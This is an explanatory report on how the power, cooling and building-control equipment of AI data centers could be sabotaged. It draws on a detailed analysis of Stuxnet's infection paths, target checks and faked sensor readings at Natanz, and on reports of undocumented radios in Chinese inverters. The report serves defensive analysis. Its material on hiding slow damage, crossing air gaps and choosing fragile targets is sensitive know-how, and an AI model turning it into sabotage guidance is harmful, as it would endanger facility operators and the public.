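# Power, cooling and building management systems as sabotage routes into AI data centers

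## What does an AI campus depend on besides its computers?

An AI campus is a site with one or more data centers where a company trains and runs large AI models. Its chips stop at once without electricity and overheat soon after they lose cooling. A data center's power, cooling, fire-protection and building-control equipment is called facility equipment, as distinct from its servers and network. Outside firms make, program and service most of it. An attacker who could switch it off, break it or make it run badly could disrupt the computing without touching a server.

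Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, will need $32 billion, a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Across 99 large sites, Epoch AI estimates that total facility power is 20 to 50 percent above the power of the computing hardware, because of cooling and other overhead. Some of this supporting equipment is visible in satellite images, where spotting backup generators and fan-topped cooling units around the walls or on the roof helps Epoch AI tell AI data centers from warehouses.

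### The controllers

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and fans. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, described in the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. A sensor measures a property, such as the water temperature in a pipe, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) carries out the correction. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, mostly with no person involved. Operators follow the process on a screen, where they can also change set points, but the screen shows only what the sensors and controllers report, so it may be wrong if someone has altered either.

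Two kinds of controller are common in data centers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates machines according to a stored program. A building management system (BMS), which NIST calls a building automation system, consists of the software and controllers that run and monitor cooling, ventilation and other building services, which may include fire alarms, lighting and door locks. The program that an engineer writes for such a device runs on top of its firmware, the software that the manufacturer stores in the device and that starts whenever the device is powered on. An owner can normally read the settings of a pump drive or a battery cabinet, but reading its firmware is much harder, and few owners try.

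### From the substation to the chip

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the power path of an AI data center as a cascade in which each step lowers the voltage and raises the current.

The campus's power supply begins at a transformer, which lowers the grid's medium voltage to about 480 volts AC. An ordinary transformer's core and windings run no software, but the equipment beside them includes programmable parts, chiefly protective relays. These measure voltage and current and open a breaker when they detect a fault. NIST notes that a relay has local programming and can act without instructions from a control center. Relays must act on their own because a fault can wreck equipment before a person has read the alarm.

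Power passes from the transformer into switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches that route it around the site. Relays control the individual breakers, and a PLC often manages the changeover between the grid and the backup generators, which usually burn diesel. Generators take time to start, so an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and electronics, carries the load until they are running. Many UPSs continuously convert the incoming alternating current to direct current, then use an inverter to convert it back. The UPS's own firmware controls these conversions, the charging of the batteries and when the UPS switches from the grid to battery power.

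Song and colleagues report that the protection in a conventional UPS normally transfers a facility to backup power after a fairly shallow voltage dip. They describe a large-scale example of this sensitivity from June 6, 2026, when a single-phase fault at a substation in central Dublin disconnected 480 megawatts of load, equal to 52 percent of Ireland's data center demand. They read the event as a warning about load that cannot ride through a brief disturbance.

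Power distribution units then divide the supply among the racks and the cooling devices, so a failure upstream can disable both. Inside a rack, power supplies conventionally deliver direct current at 48 volts. Converters on the server board step this down to about 12 volts, and regulators beside or beneath the chip lower it to about one volt. Each of these stages has its own feedback controller.

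Designers are now changing the cascade in ways that add software. A rack that draws one megawatt at 48 volts needs roughly 20,000 amperes, more than its conductors can comfortably carry, so manufacturers are moving to 800 volts of direct current. Some designs also replace the iron-core transformer with a solid-state transformer, which uses digitally controlled power converters. Song and colleagues welcome this because it lets operators steer power around the site. The change also matters for security, because the transformer was the one large device in the chain without software at its core.

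### From the chip to the open air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a modern AI data center, as Epoch AI explains, liquid coolant flows through metal plates (cold plates) and absorbs the servers' heat, then passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) contains the pumps and heat exchanger that circulate liquid between the server racks and the building's cooling plant. Its built-in controller adjusts the flow to keep temperature and pressure near their set points.

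On the building side, the water goes through a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, a cooling tower, which releases the heat to the outside air, or both in turn. The chiller has its own control panel. PLCs or the BMS usually control the tower fans and main pumps, and the BMS coordinates the whole plant. Some sites can do without the chiller, which leaves one fewer machine and one fewer controller that can fail. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a proposal for data center management software, describes liquid cooling that works with coolant at 30 to 40°C and needs no mechanical refrigeration.

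*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) describes three cooling loops at Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In the innermost loop, 25 coolant distribution units (CDUs) pump a mixture of water and glycol through 74 compute cabinets, about three cabinets per unit. Heat exchangers transfer the heat to a middle loop of pure water, which flows at 113 to 412 kilograms a second, and a second set of exchangers transfers it to the loop that feeds the cooling towers. Losing one CDU would affect a few cabinets, while losing the middle loop would affect all of them.

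Such plants often have simple controls. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* that most industrial data centers still operate reactively, with monitoring software that displays the state of the plant and feedback controllers that keep the temperature near a fixed set point. Water loops respond far more slowly than chips, which change their power draw in less than a millisecond. Song and colleagues point out that the resulting delay in removing heat can limit how hard the chips can run, especially where job-scheduling software works independently of the cooling controllers.

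### Two networks on one campus

Companies build AI campuses with job scheduling and cooling control on separate networks. The training network carries data and model weights between servers. The facility network carries readings and commands between the building management system, programmable logic controllers, uninterruptible power supplies and coolant distribution units, and it commonly has different suppliers and staff. A company can air-gap the training network, so that it has no connection to the outside world, and still leave the facility network connected to a manufacturer's monitoring service.

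According to ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems*, the networks that monitor power and cooling often extend to remote servers, corporate IT systems, mobile devices and outside cloud services. NIST explains that operational technology (OT) systems used to be isolated and ran on specialized hardware with proprietary protocols. They became considerably less isolated as owners sought remote access and business data, and designers turned to standard computers, operating systems and network protocols.

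Song and colleagues compared the rules of nine grid operators in North America, Europe and Japan, and found that every region had introduced or was considering ways to make data centers cut their demand when the grid is short of power. A data center needs a channel for receiving these requests, unless a person takes them by telephone. The researchers warn that remote coordination creates entry points for false control commands, and they are particularly concerned about the energy-management functions of newer UPSs.

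US agencies have begun to adjust their advice. In April 2026, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and four other departments and agencies published a guide to applying "zero trust" to OT (CISA 2026). Under zero trust, a system checks every request for access, wherever on the network it comes from. The guide also covers supply chain security. NIST is revising its own guide and has promised a draft for public comment in 2026.

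Disconnecting the facility network as well would remove a good deal of exposure, but an air gap stops only data, and the servers would still depend on electricity and coolant.

### Why a state might want this, and one attempt to find out

A state can steal a model to catch up with a rival or use sabotage to hold the rival back, and the threat of sabotage may itself deter. Pumps also fail and batteries burn out without sabotage, so a saboteur can deny involvement. A state could also do both. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) relays a scenario from former intelligence officers and other security professionals in which China copies what it needs from an American lab that is close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every task), then deniably sabotages the lab while Chinese companies finish the work.

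Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote the report for their firm, Gladstone AI, after a year of research. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI lab staff and executives of companies that design and build data centers. In November 2024 they went with a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel into a working data center that housed a major cloud company's AI clusters, to see how well it would withstand an attack.

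Outsiders can check little of the published text. Most interviewees are anonymous, and so is the data center. The brothers redacted the components and techniques at issue, in part because their sources asked them to, and randomized the length of the redactions so that readers could not infer anything from it. There may be good reasons for this secrecy, but it prevents other engineers from testing the claims about how cheaply an attacker could disable the site or how long repairs would take. The report also advocates building secure facilities at once, and readers cannot know which conflicting opinions, if any, came up in the interviews. The attack discussed during the visit appears under physical security, as a strike on a component, so it bears on how fragile the equipment may be but is not evidence that anyone has tampered with a controller.

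### How compromised equipment could arrive

An implant is hardware or firmware secretly added to equipment so that it can later do something its owner did not intend. The most direct opportunity to add one is during manufacture. Someone at the factory, or at a supplier of circuit boards or chips, can make the change before the product ships, and the buyer receives it new, sealed and with the correct paperwork. Harris and Harris are most concerned about this route. They list transformers, generators, UPSs and even copper cables as equipment with exposure to Chinese manufacture. They say PLCs come from a wider range of suppliers but are "under-appreciated attack channels", though their section on hardware supply chains spends only one sentence on this and gives no example. Dependence on Chinese factories shows that someone could add an implant, but showing that anyone has done so would take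 evidence from the equipment itself.

Equipment that was clean on delivery can also be compromised later. Technicians install firmware updates, swap failed boards and connect laptops to controllers to diagnose faults, and any of these visits could introduce altered code or parts, with or without the technician's knowledge. Harris and Harris observe that a data center constantly needs new components for maintenance, upgrades and replacement, so the exposure lasts as long as the site does. Many PLCs have a key switch that can block changes to their program, though it doesn't protect against firmware that was compromised before delivery. NIST advises owners to leave the key in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

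An attacker who can reach the facility network may not need an implant. Ordinary commands will open a breaker or stop a pump if they come from an account the controller accepts, and false sensor readings can lead a working controller to make the wrong correction. An air gap around the facility network blocks this route as long as nobody bridges it, but it offers much less protection against a device that was altered in the factory or by a visitor on site.

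### Interruption, damage and degradation

The attacker's gain depends on the kind of harm. In an interruption, power or cooling stops, the servers shut down, and everything works again once the supply returns. A training run loses the time needed to restart the cluster and the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume.

Damaged equipment has to be repaired or replaced, and how long that takes depends on spare parts and factory queues. Song and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's finding that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Protective devices often determine whether an incident causes lasting damage or only an interruption. For example, a relay that opens a breaker in time cuts the power but protects the transformer. NIST lists interference with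 equipment protection among the possible OT incidents because it endangers costly machines that are hard to replace.

Slow degradation is harder to recognize. The plant keeps running, but coolant arrives slightly too warm, chips slow down to prevent damage, or parts age faster than they should. NIST's list also includes sending operators false information to disguise unauthorized changes, which would let the degradation continue. Even without false information, staff would have to distinguish sabotage from wear, poor tuning and hot weather. A defect in backup batteries could easily stay hidden because the batteries are rarely used. A study that Song and colleagues cite found that data centers had used UPS batteries for less than 0.1 percent of their operational lifespan. Unless the operator tests them under load, weakened batteries may appear healthy until the grid fails.

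## What have Stuxnet and later attacks shown about damaging plants through their controllers?

The best-documented case of slow, disguised damage through controllers is Stuxnet, malware built to reprogram PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010, at least a year after it had begun to spread. Specialists have since learned a great deal about what its developers intended by analyzing the code, but they know much less about what it achieved because no public record shows how many controllers it infected or which machines it broke.

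The main public analyses of Stuxnet are by Symantec, a security company, and Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist. Symantec published a long dossier on the code in 2010 and revised it in February 2011. Langner compared the code with footage of the plant from Iranian television. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) treats Stuxnet as an American operation and points out that senior officials were happy to describe it to a New York Times reporter.

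### The plant and its weak point

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the lighter uranium atoms separate from the heavier ones. At the time of the attack, Iran grouped its centrifuges into cascades of 164 machines, arranged in 15 stages, with each stage passing its enriched gas on to the next. The machines were IR-1s, an obsolete European design that broke often. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year.

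Langner explains that Iran coped with centrifuge crashes by building new machines faster than the old ones failed and by surrounding the centrifuges with control equipment. Sensors detected a vibrating machine, and fast valves cut it off from its neighbors while the rest of the cascade kept running. When too many machines in one stage were cut off, the gas pressure rose, so Iran added a relief valve to each stage. Siemens PLCs ran this protection system, and smaller Siemens PLCs controlled the motors through frequency converters, which are power supplies that set a motor's speed.

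All this equipment kept a poor design running, but an attacker could also use it to damage the plant. Langner reproduces a photograph of the original European installation, which had no such valves and far less instrumentation. An attacker who took over its computers would have had fewer ways to raise the pressure.

### How the code reached an isolated plant

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, but malware could still reach them through the computers used to program them. A PLC has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on another computer, often a Windows laptop with the manufacturer's software, and then load it onto the PLC.

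McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the earliest known version of Stuxnet spread only through project files, in which engineers keep PLC programs. It moved when someone carried an infected file on a removable drive or shared it, for example by email. Langner concludes that the attackers must have had a way to reach the computers of people who worked on the plant.

Later versions spread by themselves through removable drives and local networks, even to computers without the Siemens software. They also carried digital certificates that the attackers had stolen from two hardware companies, so Windows accepted parts of the malware as legitimate drivers. (The same trick would defeat an owner who checks only that a firmware update has a valid signature.)

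Each copy of these versions of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used the lists from 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points at five organizations, all of which had a presence in Iran. The attackers targeted one organization in three separate months. At another, one USB stick infected three computers. The shortest time between the attackers finishing a version and infecting the first computer was twelve hours, if the computers' clocks were right.

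The evidence does not show how Stuxnet entered the plant. Symantec identifies the five organizations only by letters, and it labels as speculation its account of the last step, in which a contractor or insider brings in a drive. Langner is more confident that contractors carried the code in unwittingly, since they had weaker security than Natanz and were allowed to connect their equipment to its controllers. Albright and colleagues thought plant employees might have brought it from their own infected computers. In all of these accounts, an authorized person brings the code in on an ordinary laptop or drive, which an air gap does not prevent.

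By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. Langner thinks Natanz's contractors took it to their other clients, whose own contractors and remote connections spread it further. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet, because an infected PLC held only the sabotage code and could not infect a laptop, and the malware never tried random internet addresses. If he is right, a company that services equipment at several data centers could carry malware between them in the same way, however well each one isolates its network.

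The attackers also gave up much of their control over Stuxnet. Symantec reasons that the target computers probably could not reach an outside server, so the developers put everything needed for the sabotage into the program. Updates could pass from one infected machine to another inside the plant, but Langner found no code that could have removed Stuxnet from an infected controller. In August 2010 Iran cut the connection to the attackers' servers, and the attackers could no longer change or follow the campaign.

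Stuxnet was not implanted at the factory, so it is weak evidence that anyone could hide an implant in a pump drive or battery cabinet. However, Langner writes that saboteurs had earlier supplied Iran with manipulated mechanical and electrical equipment, and Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant. Neither account gives enough detail to judge how the tampering worked.

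### How it recognized its target

According to McDonald and colleagues, the early version of Stuxnet checked that it was at Natanz by reading the labels that engineers give every valve and sensor in the PLC project. The labels had to match the numbering of the plant's halls, the number of cascades in a hall, and the way Iran divided 164 centrifuges among 15 stages. The code then scored the cascades, of which there could be up to 18, by their configuration and selected the six with the highest scores. It waited until the plant was running steadily, which in some cases took about a month, and needed no outside signal to start the attack.

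The later version acted only where it found enough frequency converters from two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. Stuxnet therefore found nothing to attack on nearly all of the 100,000 computers it infected.

They also required information that few people had. Iran had never told the IAEA which converters it used at Natanz, and the agency's inspectors did not know. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant had either make. They linked the code to Natanz mainly because the normal motor speed in the code almost exactly matched that of the IR-1. The labels that McDonald and colleagues later found made the link much stronger.

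Stuxnet's attack on the valves was so precisely tailored that, as Langner notes, it would have stopped working if Iran had changed the number of centrifuges or stages in a cascade. Iran later made such changes, and the attackers could not be sure from one year to the next that the attack would still work.

### Closing valves, then changing speeds

The early version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but could not get out. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it cut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges, and pressure rose in the others. Higher pressure puts more stress on the rotors.

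Meanwhile the malware sat between the PLC's normal program and the plant. The normal program kept running, but it received a looped 21-second recording of earlier sensor readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The control-room screens and automatic alarms relied on the same false readings. The relief valves had their own small controllers, and Langner believes Stuxnet got around these by corrupting the calibration of the pressure sensors, though he says some uncertainty remains.

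Analysts disagree about how much damage the attackers wanted. Langner says the code monitored the centrifuges closely and broke off before the gas could solidify. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, and Iranian engineers would soon have found the cause. He thinks the aim was to wear out the rotors so that they failed early, perhaps weeks later. The Institute for Science and International Security also thought the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without arousing suspicion. By contrast, McDonald and colleagues expected serious damage to the whole enrichment system. Nobody has published plant data showing what this attack did to a cascade.

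The version that appeared in June 2009 attacked the motors instead of the valves. It drove the centrifuges well above their normal speed for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them down and brought them back up to speed. An IR-1 rotor shakes at certain speeds between rest and full speed, and it can break each time it passes through them.

Stuxnet showed operators recorded readings only during the attack on the valves, according to Langner, who helped to uncover the recording. Many accounts wrongly say it did so during the attack on the motors as well. That attack suspended the PLC's normal program, so the speeds stored in its memory stopped updating, and any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal value. Centrifuges run at constant speed, so a frozen number looked right. Albright and colleagues add that the malware switched off the converters' warnings.

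Stuxnet's deception covered only what passed through the infected controllers. It could not hide the change in sound when 164 centrifuges slowed down and sped up together, and Langner thinks experienced staff would have noticed this if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall.

The attackers' reasons for changing their method are uncertain. McDonald and colleagues infer from the change that the first attack had not met all its goals, and the code differs enough to suggest that other developers took over. Langner offers several explanations, including that the attackers may have lost access to the people who could carry the early version in, or that new people in charge may have cared less about discovery. These are inferences from the code, and no one involved has confirmed them in the published analyses.

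The early version was better hidden. Someone submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but antivirus companies took about six years to recognize it, and by then they had the later versions to compare it with. The version that attacked the motors lasted about a year before antivirus researchers found it. Its effects on Windows computers made it conspicuous, and nothing suggests that a broken centrifuge led the researchers to it.

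### How many centrifuges did Iran lose?

IAEA inspectors reported every quarter how many cascades were installed and how many were enriching uranium. Albright and colleagues used these reports to follow a hall called A26, which held 2,952 centrifuges in 18 cascades. Twelve of the cascades were enriching in June 2009, ten by August and six by November. A serious problem then occurred sometime before the end of January 2010, and the February report showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades, or 1,804 machines.

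Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. At the ordinary failure rate of up to ten percent a year, a hall of that size would lose around 300 machines a year. A bad batch of parts could also have caused a cluster of failures, but they found it odd that Iran's second hall would be worse built than its first, and that the machines would have run for so long before failing.

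The dates fit Stuxnet reasonably well. The earliest infection Symantec traced was on June 23, 2009, shortly before the decline in A26 began. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites a year and several months before, but claimed his staff had stopped it before it did any harm. A few days later President Ahmadinejad said software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

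The most widespread version of Stuxnet, responsible for 69 percent of the infections that Symantec traced, dates from March 2010, after A26 had already lost its centrifuges. If Stuxnet broke them, an earlier version with far fewer recorded infections did it. Symantec warns that it recovered few samples from 2009, so the real difference in infections may be smaller.

Albright and colleagues called their assessment preliminary and phrased its main claim as a question. Langner, who has no doubt about the target, also accepts that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could have had another cause. The loss of about 1,000 centrifuges is well supported. Stuxnet probably caused it, but that conclusion is based on timing and on what the code could do.

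### Did it delay Iran's program?

Kaspersky Lab, a security company, said Stuxnet might have set Iran's nuclear program back by five years or more, but Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, thought the evidence suggested otherwise. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), she calls the evidence of the worm's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and judges that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she bases her argument on the IAEA's physical inventories, which show the plant performing better each year, even while Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it.

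Other figures support her account of output. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) put Iran's total production of low-enriched uranium at 2,152 kilograms by the end of October 2010. The Cato Institute, which argues that cyberattacks on Iran would not work, reports that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Even Albright and colleagues found that production rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while Iran was losing centrifuges.

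Both sides agree that Iran made more enriched uranium every year, but they disagree about how much it would have made without the attack. Albright and colleagues point out that the centrifuges were producing far less than their design allowed and that Iran had probably hoped for more. Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster without the attack, but she will not call that a setback. The inspection reports cannot settle the disagreement because they record only what Iran produced.

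By early 2011, Stuxnet's effect on Iran's enrichment program looked smaller than the headlines had suggested. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft from Albright's institute, which concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, whom the Cato Institute quotes, likewise says that Stuxnet at best slowed the rate of enrichment temporarily. In November 2010, the IAEA reported a halt to enrichment. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, called the halt mysterious and asked whether Stuxnet was responsible.

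Langner's estimate of a two-year setback is harder to reconcile with the production figures, but his explanation of why the delay was not longer is more useful. He writes that in the summer of 2010 Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in reserve, so even destroying every running machine would not have caused a longer delay. Together, the two numbers roughly match the IAEA's count of installed centrifuges, so much of this reserve may have been standing idle in the halls. According to Daily Alert, Iran brought in hundreds of new machines to replace the broken ones, despite sanctions that barred it from buying nuclear equipment.

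Barzashka argues that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran on balance, because it made Iranian engineers more careful about protecting their plants and persuaded the rest of the world that the program was in trouble while it was still progressing. The claim about the engineers is plausible, since a victim that knows about one attack will look for the next. Whether the benefit outweighed the loss of perhaps a thousand centrifuges is a matter of judgment.

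### Damage without the disguise

Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went toward concealing it. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can avoid most of that cost.

In March 2007, before the attack on Natanz, engineers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory staged a simulated cyberattack on a large electrical generator. The Aurora test, as it became known, showed that such an attack could physically destroy the machine. The laboratory was working on its own generator, so the test did not show how an intruder would reach one.

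Natanz lost power in April 2021, and media accounts suggested that saboteurs had targeted the electricity supply. Albright told The Intercept (2021) that he thought their real target was the centrifuges. He argued that power is easy to restore, even when electrical equipment is damaged, so enrichment could have resumed quickly. But centrifuges have to slow down gradually. If the main and backup supplies fail together, the rotors vibrate, and some break or even disintegrate. No one had confirmed his suspicion, but his reasoning does not depend on how the saboteurs cut the power.

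Centrifuge rotors must spin down gently, so the blackout that Albright describes would have destroyed machines at Natanz that took time to replace. Servers have no such rotors, and a blackout at an AI campus would normally only interrupt their work. Langner analyzes an attack by looking first for the part of a plant that is physically fragile, then for the controller that could push it past its limits, and only then for a way into the controller.

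### How far the comparison with a data center holds

An attacker needs to understand the physical process that the controllers run. Langner argues that the Natanz attackers had to build a working centrifuge cascade and run it with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. Symantec thought the software alone might have taken five to ten core developers six months, working with a copy of the plant's control equipment. A data center is much easier to study because its pumps, chillers and UPSs are commercial products that a state can buy and test, and no part of the cooling process is secret.

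An attacker needs little knowledge of a site to stop a pump, but a great deal to make a cooling plant run slightly badly for months while showing believable readings, because each site programs its controllers differently and keeps adjusting them. Chips also measure their own temperature, and those measurements travel over the training network, so false readings in the building management system would not change them. At Natanz, the operators' screens depended on the controllers that Stuxnet had infected. Data center operators also have the chip temperatures, which can reveal false readings only if somebody compares the two.

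The equipment is also more standard, which favors the attacker. Langner expected imitators to leave unusual plants like Natanz alone and attack ordinary infrastructure, where a handful of vendors supply each industry and many sites have similar or identical configurations. An engineer who knows one of these plants therefore knows much about the others. At the PLC level, Stuxnet also relied on features the manufacturer had included deliberately. A manufacturer can fix a programming error fairly quickly, but a feature that customers use tends to stay for years. Langner reports that one weakness in the Siemens engineering software took two years to fix, and that others were still unfixed when he wrote.

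Standard equipment also creates a problem within a single campus. Owners install spare pumps and extra UPSs so that one failure will not stop the site. This works well against wear, because machines seldom wear out at the same time. But if all the units are the same model with the same firmware, a deliberately planted fault could appear in all of them at once, and the spares would fail along with the rest. Buying from two manufacturers would reduce the risk but add some cost for training and parts.

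Stuxnet's two attacks at Natanz differed in whether the protection system could still protect the centrifuges while the control software gave false readings. In the attack on the valves, the protection system was itself a set of programmable controllers, and Stuxnet used it to do the damage. In the attack on the motors, the protection system kept working and could still isolate broken centrifuges. Albright and colleagues thought that safety systems outside Stuxnet's reach might have saved some of the machines. Symantec had told them that it found no code to stop the plant from emptying its centrifuges of gas in an emergency. Langner agrees that the protection system was still running, and takes this as more evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe.

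Data centers have both physical and programmable protection. A fuse melts when the current is too high, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, regardless of what any computer reports. A programmable relay usually works better, but it is only as reliable as its settings and firmware. Langner warns that protection systems often run on the same hardware as the controllers they are supposed to back up. The redundancy in safety systems is designed to handle failed components, not attackers. Even without finding an implant, an owner can look for weaknesses by going through the drawings and checking what would protect each expensive machine if every controller nearby gave the wrong command.

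Iran's quick recovery from Stuxnet is probably the part of the case that applies least to AI data centers. Iran made its own centrifuges and had thousands of spares because it expected them to break. The owner of an AI campus buys large transformers and chillers from other companies, expects them to last for decades, and is unlikely to have a spare set.

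## What was found inside Chinese-made inverters, batteries and transformers?

Critics of Chinese-made power equipment worry that manufacturers could ship it with malicious parts already inside, whereas Stuxnet reached Natanz on ordinary laptops and drives. The best-known claim of this kind is a Reuters report from May 14, 2025, that US experts had found unexplained communication equipment inside Chinese solar inverters. AI campuses have inverters in their UPSs, and some also have them in large on-site batteries or solar plants.

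### Two unnamed sources

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that experts who take grid equipment apart to check its security had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese-made inverters. One of them said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Neither source had permission to talk to the press.

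The claim about batteries therefore came from one person. Neither source would name a manufacturer or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not find out how many products the experts had opened. The description would be consistent with radios in one of every thousand inverters or in half of them.

Inverters normally allow remote access for updates and maintenance, and utilities usually install firewalls to stop them from communicating directly with China. A cellular radio makes its own connection, so commands sent through it could bypass the firewall. Experts told Reuters that someone could then switch inverters off or change their settings and cause widespread blackouts. One of the two sources called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid".

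Someone could control an inverter through an unlisted radio only if the radio had power, a network to join and a link to the circuits that run the inverter, and if the firmware acted on what the radio received. Reuters described no test of these conditions and gave no evidence of who had ordered the parts or why.

The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the discovery. Its spokesman said the functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to understand everything their equipment could do. The department also said that getting manufacturers to disclose and document those functions was a significant challenge, which comes close to acknowledging that some equipment has undocumented functions.

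In *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, security expert Schneier (2025) called the Reuters article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. pv magazine warned in *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) that it could not verify the information. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of smearing China's infrastructure achievements, but the reply Reuters quoted did not discuss the devices.

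Western industry groups were more willing to believe the report. In PV Tech's *'Rogue' devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), the head of the US solar association called the issue serious and said it was one more reason for Congress to keep tax credits for domestic manufacturing. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese imports, wanted rigorous audits and full lists of the software in each product. Neither group said it had examined a device.

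### Why an undocumented radio might be there

A week after the Reuters story, the trade association Green Power Denmark announced the discovery of unexplained components on imported circuit boards. Jacobsen and McFarlane reported for Reuters that a routine examination had found the components before anyone installed the boards in Denmark's energy supply network. The association's technical director, Jorgen Christensen, would not say which country the boards came from or what the components could do. He said there might be an innocent explanation, because the manufacturer might have designed the boards for several purposes, some of which might need the extra parts. He still thought the parts had no place in energy equipment.

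Some newspapers took the Danish discovery as support for the US reports. But the association soon said the components were not in solar inverters and had no connection with those reports, according to pv magazine. At that point it was still investigating and asking its suppliers why the parts were there.

Electronics manufacturers commonly share designs across products to save money. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that they like to use one chip with a built-in radio in many products because it reduces stock and development work. The reader would also have expected to find radios in grid equipment because governments have spent years asking for "smart" grids that can communicate with the devices attached to them. This is only a blog comment, but it fits what Christensen said about the Danish boards.

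A radio might also be there for servicing. Manufacturers sometimes keep access to their products for warranty or safety purposes, and a cellular modem lets them reach a battery at a remote site without using the customer's network. The third possibility is incomplete documentation, since a manufacturer may list only the communication features it has switched on for a particular customer.

Network activity could help separate these explanations from sabotage. Another of Schneier's readers noted that a cellular radio in the United States has to use an American network, whose operator can tell that the device is connecting even if it cannot tell who is at the other end. An unused modem with no subscription would leave no such trace. Regular, unexplained connections would be much more worrying than the presence of the part. Even a radio installed for innocent reasons could be a risk, because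 an attacker who learns about an idle modem may be able to use it.

### What US agencies have said since

The Department of Energy followed up the press reports with an analysis dated January 20, 2026, which it shared with some companies in the industry but did not publish. WKZO, a Michigan radio station that carries Reuters stories, quotes its main finding: "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality" in the inverters examined. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), whose reporter saw the document, says the department's national laboratories inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documentation. The department judged both cases unintentional and not malicious.

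These two cases may be the ones Reuters's sources had in mind, but no public evidence links them to the Reuters report. They support the department's own suggestion that poor paperwork was the explanation. The department advised owners to check which communication features their inverters actually have and to disable those they don't need.

A sample of 30 cannot settle much about the millions of inverters in use. Even if the laboratories had picked theirs at random and found no implants, they could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one in ten of the inverters in use contained one. A careful attacker might alter only the few units meant for a particular customer, and a random sample would almost certainly miss those. The analysis also covered inverters, so it does not resolve the claim about cellular radios in batteries.

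The department said that undocumented communications in a single inverter were unlikely to affect the whole grid, and that coordinated manipulation at many sites could do more harm but would be harder to carry out. The consultancy DNV estimated that an attacker would need to compromise about 3 gigawatts of generation to significantly affect Europe's grid. This is less reassuring for the owner of a data center, because an attacker needs to compromise only the equipment on one campus to disrupt it.

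Other federal agencies wrote as if the discovery were established. On August 20, 2025, the Federal Highway Administration sent a four-page note about undocumented cellular radios in "certain foreign-manufactured" inverters and battery management systems, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). Such equipment powers roadside signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. The agency recommended listing every inverter, scanning for unexpected radio signals and removing any undocumented radios.

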